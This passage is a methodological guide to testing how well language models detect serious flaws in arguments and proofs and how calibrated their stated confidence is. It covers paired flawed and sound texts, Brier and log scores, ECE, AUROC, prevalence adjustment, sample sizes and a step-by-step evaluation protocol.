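Philosophers also test definitions by looking for counterexamples. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), language models did this, starting from a philosopher's simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "game", "friend" and "to lie". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and then they repeated both steps. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself in games of ten rounds, while three other models took turns in games of 50 rounds.

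Some counterexamples were clearly good. For example, a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying herself is still playing a game, so a game can't just be an activity done for fun. The experts disagreed about others. Three of five raters thought that a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is a counterexample to the claim that accusing someone means saying that they did something wrong.

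The five raters, all philosophers or linguists, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. Yet Opus agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement between pairs of raters was low, ranging from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance. The raters also differed on how important each counterexample was.

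A model that accepts too many objections would label some adequate definitions as flawed, so it is a risky judge for a test of no-flaw verdicts.

By Opus's generous standard, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth to tenth rounds were. In the longer games, the share fell from 48% to 9%. Improvements in the definitions don't seem to fully explain this decline, because Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after about two rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, often by adding special cases.

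A critic that stopped objecting when it ran out of good counterexamples might therefore stop at a definition no more accurate than one from the second round. The evidence for this is limited, because Opus may have overlooked flaws when it rated accuracy, and its five-point scale may miss small improvements. The models also had to produce a counterexample in every round, so Drucker and Mahowald didn't observe any model deciding to stop. To test that, an evaluator could let the model answer "none" and then ask philosophers to look for counterexamples to those definitions.

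### Planted fallacies and valid twins

Researchers can work around the lack of ground truth by planting a clear logical error in an argument and testing the model on both the flawed version and a matching valid one, much like the paired versions of research papers. Three recent studies come close to doing this for ordinary prose arguments, but no dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to do it fully and also let the model answer that there is no flaw, although a longer search might find one.

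- For *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a team of AI agents wrote persuasive fallacious arguments about questions with a known answer. The aim was to see whether models resist fallacies, which doesn't require a valid twin.
- *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and models rate the logic of comments with and without fallacies. The models gave their highest ratings among the fallacious comments to appeals to nature and to tradition. They were also highly confident when judging fallacious comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more confident about these than about the others.
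- *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) asked nine models whether sentences contained a logical fallacy, so they could answer no. They tended to report too many fallacies, perhaps because a question about fallacies led them to expect one.

The high confidence in *Label Over Logic?* isn't necessarily overconfidence, because a model that is 95% sure of its low rating for a bad argument may well be right.

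Logical fallacies would cover only some of the ways philosophical arguments go wrong. An evaluator could make more realistic pairs by changing what the author claims. In the "ought" argument, the conclusion does follow from the premises. If the author of the twin claims only this, and doesn't mention deriving an "ought" from an "is", the objection to the second premise no longer applies. Similarly, the objection about infinite amounts of good doesn't apply to a defence of utilitarianism limited to finite cases.

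Such a twin may still have other flaws, so the evaluator should check whether the model responds differently to the two versions, as with the paired papers.

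## Scoring stated confidence that no serious flaw exists

An evaluator who has both flawed texts and controls can check a model's stated confidence as well as its verdicts. Two questions are worth asking the model about each text:

- How likely is it that this text has no serious flaw?
- If it had a serious flaw, how likely were you to find it?

The first question is about the text, so the evaluator scores the answer against whether the text is sound. The second is about the model's search, so the evaluator compares the answer with measured flaw recall. A model can reasonably give very different answers to the two. For a textbook proof it can barely follow, it might answer 98% to the first, because nearly all textbook proofs are sound, and 20% to the second, because it would probably miss a flaw. For a first draft on a subject it knows well, 60% and 80% could be reasonable.

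### When the two answers contradict each other

The prevalence formula from the first section connects the two answers. Suppose a model finds a share r of serious flaws, and is equally likely to make some other, mistaken objection whether or not the text has a flaw that it finds. Mistaken objections then reduce the number of sound texts it clears and the number of flawed texts it clears by the same proportion, so they cancel out:

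P(sound | none reported) = (1 − π) / ((1 − π) + π(1 − r))

An evaluator can show that a model's stated probabilities are inconsistent without knowing whether the text is sound. Suppose the evaluator tells the model that half the texts are flawed. The model reports no flaw in one text, gives a 90% probability that it is sound, and gives a 30% probability that it would have found a flaw if there were one. If the 30% is right, the no-flaw verdict raises the probability that the text is sound only from 50% to 59%. To justify 90%, the model would have to find 89% of flaws, so at least one of its two estimates must be wrong.

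If the evaluator doesn't give the model the prevalence, the same answers can be consistent, because they fit a prior probability of 86% that such a text is sound. The evaluator can also ask the model for this prior.

Scoring the second question only on flawed texts that the model cleared is unfair, because the model missed the flaw in every one of them. Even a model that finds 80% of flaws and says so will look badly overconfident. To avoid this, the evaluator can use paired texts, asking the second question about the sound version and then checking in a new session whether the model finds the flaw planted in the other version.

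Models may not be good at answering the second question. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) had models predict their accuracy on several kinds of visual question. With no record of past answers, their predictions were off by 22 percentage points on average. After they saw 15 past questions of each kind, with their answers marked right or wrong, the error fell to 12.3 points, but using the accuracy on those 15 questions as the prediction gave an error of 8.7 points. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated only weakly (0.24) with measured rates, even when they saw the exact test questions. When models got their own measured history instead, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same histories.

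These two studies suggest that anyone who needs to know a model's recall should measure it, and use the model's own estimate mainly to look for contradictions, though neither study was about finding flaws.

### The Brier score and the log score

The model from the first section reviews 100 texts, 50 of which are flawed. It clears 20 flawed texts and 35 sound ones, each time stating 90% confidence that the text is sound. Only 35 of the 55 cleared texts, or 64%, are sound.

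The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, counting a sound text as 1 and a flawed one as 0. Lower is better. For the cleared texts it is

(35 × (0.9 − 1)² + 20 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 55 = 0.301

If the model had said 64% each time, its score would have been 0.231. The difference, 0.070, is the square of the gap between 90% and 64%. In general, if the evaluator groups texts by stated probability p, and a share f of the texts in a group are sound, the group's score splits into two parts:

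Brier score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is miscalibration, which anyone can remove by replacing p with f. The second part remains after that correction, and the model can lower it only by better separating sound texts from flawed ones.

The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. It penalizes errors much more heavily when the model was nearly certain.

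| Probability given to each of the 55 cleared texts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.231 | 0.655 |
| 90% | 0.301 | 0.904 |
| 99% | 0.356 | 1.681 |
| 100% | 0.364 | infinite |

The log score is the better choice when a wrong "99%" would do far more harm than a wrong "90%". But a single wrong "100%" makes the score infinite, so the evaluator should decide in advance to treat answers above 99% as 99% and answers below 1% as 1%.

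Both scores are proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Average absolute error isn't proper, because it can reward exaggeration. If a text has a 64% chance of being sound, the expected absolute error is 0.46 for a model that says 64% and 0.36 for one that says 100%.

Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of soundness to each of the 45 texts in which it reports a flaw. Fifteen of them, or 33%, are sound.

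| Stated probability | Texts | Share sound | Miscalibration | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 64% | 0.070 | 0.231 | 0.301 |
| 30% | 45 | 33% | 0.001 | 0.222 | 0.223 |
| All | 100 | 50% | 0.039 | 0.227 | 0.266 |

Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and the model does worse than that. Its answers still carry information, because with the miscalibration removed its score would be 0.227, slightly better than 0.25.

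### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of texts that are sound against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model has one point well below the diagonal, at 90% stated and 64% sound, and one just above it, at 30% stated and 33% sound. When a model gives many different probabilities, the evaluator groups them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plots the average for each bin.

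Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. Here it is

0.55 × 26.4 + 0.45 × 3.3 ≈ 16 percentage points

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the evaluator should also report the average stated probability minus the share of sound texts. Here the difference is 63% − 50% = 13 percentage points, so the model is overconfident overall.

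With few texts, ECE makes even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten texts that each have an 80% chance of being sound, the share that are actually sound will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance.

ECE also gives a perfect score to the uninformative model from the first section, which stated 50% confidence for every text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero.

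### Asking models whether their own code is secure

No study from 2026 appears to have asked models how likely it is that somebody else's argument has no serious flaw, then scored the answers on both flawed texts and controls. In the closest study, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular security flaw. In a separate call, they asked each model for the probability that the code it had just written was secure, then attacked the code with automated tests.

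| Model | Share of code that was secure | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 |

Nearly all of the error was overconfidence, but the question and the label didn't match. The model was told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, which check whether it does its job, but code was labeled secure only if it really passed those tests and also resisted the attacks. A model could therefore be right that its code would resist attack and still lose points because the code didn't work. Calibration improved when Siddiq and colleagues scored only the code that worked, so the mismatch may explain some of the overconfidence. SPOT's prompt and its list of errors have a similar mismatch.

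The study also measured "False Trust", the share of all code samples that were insecure but that the model rated at least 80% likely to be secure. The published tables give inconsistent rates, such as about 34% in one and 17% in another for GPT-4o-mini. Someone reading a no-flaw verdict needs to know what share of cleared texts are flawed, and even a reliable False Trust figure would not show this, because it is a share of all samples. In the worked example, False Trust is 20% (20 of 100 texts), but 36% of the texts that the model cleared are flawed.

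GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old, lightweight models, and overconfidence isn't universal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently underconfident. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states a suitably low confidence. An evaluator therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or from other models' calibration.

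### Calibration without discrimination

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, had models prove 398 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers and state their confidence in each proof. GPT-5.5 then judged each proof three times, and a proof passed if at least two of the judgments accepted it. The researchers measured calibration with root-mean-square error, which is like ECE except that it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root.

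| Model and effort setting | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1% |

Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get an error close to zero by giving every proof a 2% chance. Opus's low errors are consistent with confidence that stays near its low acceptance rate, so they don't show that it can pick out its rare good proofs. They do suggest that it didn't routinely give high confidence to proofs that failed.

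A Brier score can mislead in the same way. A model that always stated 2% confidence would score about 0.02, far below the 0.25 that looked poor in the worked example. The evaluator should compare each Brier score with the score a model would get by always stating the share of sound texts in that set.

Scoring only the cleared texts would make this problem worse. Suppose a model clears only two of 100 texts, gives each a 95% chance of being sound, and is right about both. It scores very well on those two, but it may have given the other 48 sound texts the same 40% as the 50 flawed ones. The evaluator can only find that out by collecting a probability for every text. The evaluator should also report the share of texts a model clears alongside its accuracy on them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that researchers studying models that may decline to answer look at precision at a given level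 of coverage.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of soundness to a randomly chosen sound text than to a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the probabilities rank the texts no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly.

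In the worked example, the model states 90% confidence for 70% of the sound texts and 40% of the flawed ones, and 30% confidence for the rest. If each sound text is paired with each flawed one, the sound text gets the higher confidence in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6), and the two tie in 46%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. Changing the 90% to 64% would fix most of the miscalibration but leave the AUROC at 0.65, because the order of the texts stays the same. A model that states 2% every time has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair ties.

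*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) shows that the two kinds of measure can disagree. It compared two ways of predicting whether answers from Gemma, an open-weight Google model, were correct. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer had a slightly better AUROC of 0.76 but a worse ECE of 0.20. When Gemma checked its answers, it approved 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Yes-or-no verdicts with those rates have an AUROC of only 0.65, so the probabilities seem to contain information that the verdicts lack.

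A model's confidence can also be highest where its judgment is worst. In *Label Over Logic?*, models tended to be more confident about the types of fallacy they rated as more logical, so low confidence wouldn't have identified the fallacies that fooled them most. People also rated hasty generalisations as fairly logical, but were less confident about them.

Studies don't all use "calibration" to mean the same thing, so readers who compare them should check what each one measures. For example, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is called discrimination.

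### Using the results where flaws are rarer or more common

Half the texts in a test may be flawed when only a tenth of a user's texts are. If everything else stays the same, the evaluator can adjust a probability by shifting its log odds. For a probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. If the prevalence of flaws is π₁ in the test and π₂ in the user's texts, then

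new log odds = old log odds + ln((1 − π₂) / π₂) − ln((1 − π₁) / π₁)

In the worked example, 64% of the cleared texts are sound, so the odds are 35 to 20, or 1.75, and the log odds are 0.56. If a tenth of all the texts are flawed instead of half, the log odds rise by ln(9) ≈ 2.20 to 2.76, a probability of 94%. If 80% are flawed, the same calculation gives 30%. Both probabilities match the table in the first section.

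The evaluator has to correct the miscalibration before shifting the model's stated confidence. Shifting the stated 90% directly would give 98.8% for the set in which a tenth of the arguments are flawed, but the correct figure is 94%.

Like the prevalence formula, the shift assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both sets. If the user's texts have subtler flaws and the model clears 60% of the flawed ones instead of 40%, the share of cleared texts that are sound falls from 94% to 91%, or from 64% to 54% if half the texts are flawed. The shift also counts the prevalence twice if the model's stated confidence already reflects it, perhaps because the text is recognizably from a textbook. Users rarely know the prevalence exactly. If it is between 5% and 20%, the probability that a cleared text is sound is between 97% and 88%.

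Calibration can get much worse on a harder task. When Siddiq and colleagues moved from short programs to fixing security flaws in real projects, GPT-4o-mini's ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.70, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.16 to 0.72. These starting points come from a different table than the ECEs above. Changing the prevalence alone wouldn't correct for this difference between tasks. Earlier studies of models' confidence as judges didn't test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026).

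### A calibrated model can still clear half of the flawed texts

Clearing a text only when a calibrated model is at least 99% sure it has no serious flaw does not guarantee a false no-flaw rate of 1% or less. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the mirror-image problem, in which a similar rule fails to limit how often good work is wrongly rejected.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reads 100,000 texts and gives 99,000 of them a 99.5% chance of being sound and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. The first group then contains 495 flawed texts and the second contains 500. The rule clears the whole first group, including 495 of the 995 flawed texts, so the false no-flaw rate is about 50%.

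Only 0.5% of the cleared texts are flawed, so a reader can still rely on a no-flaw verdict. But the rule would be a poor safeguard for a journal that wants to catch most flawed submissions, because half of them would pass.

Sadhuka and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. They recalibrated the scores of models that check other models' work step by step, and rejected the work whenever a score fell below the error rate they were willing to accept. They still rejected more good work than intended, partly because they checked the score after every step, and each check was another chance to reject good work by mistake.

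Their solution is to set the cutoff using labelled examples. To control the false no-flaw rate, an evaluator would look at the probabilities that the model gives to texts with known flaws, and set the cutoff high enough that few of those texts pass. With n flawed texts, a target rate α and an accepted risk δ that the guarantee fails, this is possible only if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

To be 95% confident that at most 10% of flawed texts are wrongly cleared, the evaluator needs to test at least 29 flawed texts. With exactly 29, the cutoff must be high enough that none of them passes. With fewer, the evaluator cannot safely clear any text.

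Even a modest guarantee can require more labelled texts than most evaluators have. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) used 67 to 158 labelled problems and seven small models, and tried to guarantee that the error rate among accepted answers was at most three quarters of the rate among all answers. For 15 of the 21 combinations of model and confidence measure, the standard method could accept no answers in at least 90% of the random samples of labelled problems. The paper's improved method raised the average share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%.

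### Uncertain labels

Suppose five of the 50 controls in the worked example have a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. If the model clears them at the same rate as the texts with planted flaws, it clears two, and the share of cleared texts that are sound falls from 64% (35 of 55) to 60% (33 of 55). If the hidden flaws are so subtle that the model misses all five, the share falls to 55% (30 of 55). If instead five of the planted errors are harmless and the model clears four of those texts, the share rises from 64% to 71% (39 of 55).

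To estimate these errors, people can recheck a random sample of the texts without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample should include both controls that the model cleared and controls that it objected to.

Experts sometimes disagree about how much a known flaw matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems. Two experts graded 48 of these solutions from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. If "serious" meant losing at least two points, a one-point disagreement could change a solution's label.

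When experts disagree about whether a text is sound, the evaluator can use the share who consider it sound as the label. For the proposal to relocate households, three of the four raters' scores made the objection serious at a threshold of 0.4, so the label would be 0.25. A model that gave this text a 90% chance of being sound would have an average Brier score of 0.61 across the four raters. The best possible answer, 25%, would score 0.19. The evaluator should calculate this minimum for each disputed text before judging a model by its score.

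### Small samples

A model that misses none of 24 planted flaws could still have a miss rate of about 12%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of such a result (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). Suppose half the texts in a set are flawed, and the model gives a no-flaw verdict to 70% of the sound texts and to every text whose flaw it misses. Up to 14% of its no-flaw verdicts could then be wrong, so even a perfect score on 24 flaws doesn't establish that 90% confidence is justified. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same certainty, the model would have to find all of 59 flaws. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to find all of 299. Repeated runs on the same text don't count as separate flaws, for the same reasons that apply to the effective sample size.

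With a small set of texts, it is easier to show that a model is overconfident than to measure by how much. When 35 of 55 cleared texts are sound, the 95% interval for the share of cleared texts that are sound is about 50% to 75%. That is enough to reject the model's stated confidence of 90%, but not to tell whether 55% or 70% should replace it.

Measuring discrimination requires enough texts with serious flaws and enough without. In *TCSAlgBench*, Opus 4.8 had only seven to nine accepted proofs at each effort setting. With eight accepted proofs and 390 rejected ones, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which would make it hard to tell how well the model's confidence distinguishes accepted proofs from rejected ones.

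### A short protocol

1. Define "serious", and use the same definition in the prompt and the answer key. Choose the scores and any cutoffs before the first run.
2. Collect at least 59 flawed texts and a similar number of controls, in matched pairs where possible. Include some natural flaws.
3. Show the model each text in a new session. Ask for a verdict, any serious flaw it found, and the probability that there is none, and make clear that "none" is an acceptable verdict.
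4. Ask how likely the model was to find a serious flaw if there had been one. Compare its answers with measured recall, and check whether they are consistent with its other probabilities.
5. Report recall, the false no-flaw rate and the share of controls that the model clears.
6. Score the probabilities for all the texts. Give the Brier score next to the score for always stating the share of sound texts, along with a reliability diagram and the AUROC.
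7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole texts, or whole pairs, with all their runs.
8. Have people recheck a random sample of labels without seeing the verdicts, and recalculate the scores without the disputed texts.
9. Fit any correction to the probabilities on one part of the set and test it on the rest. Then shift the corrected probabilities to several plausible prevalences for the texts that users will check.
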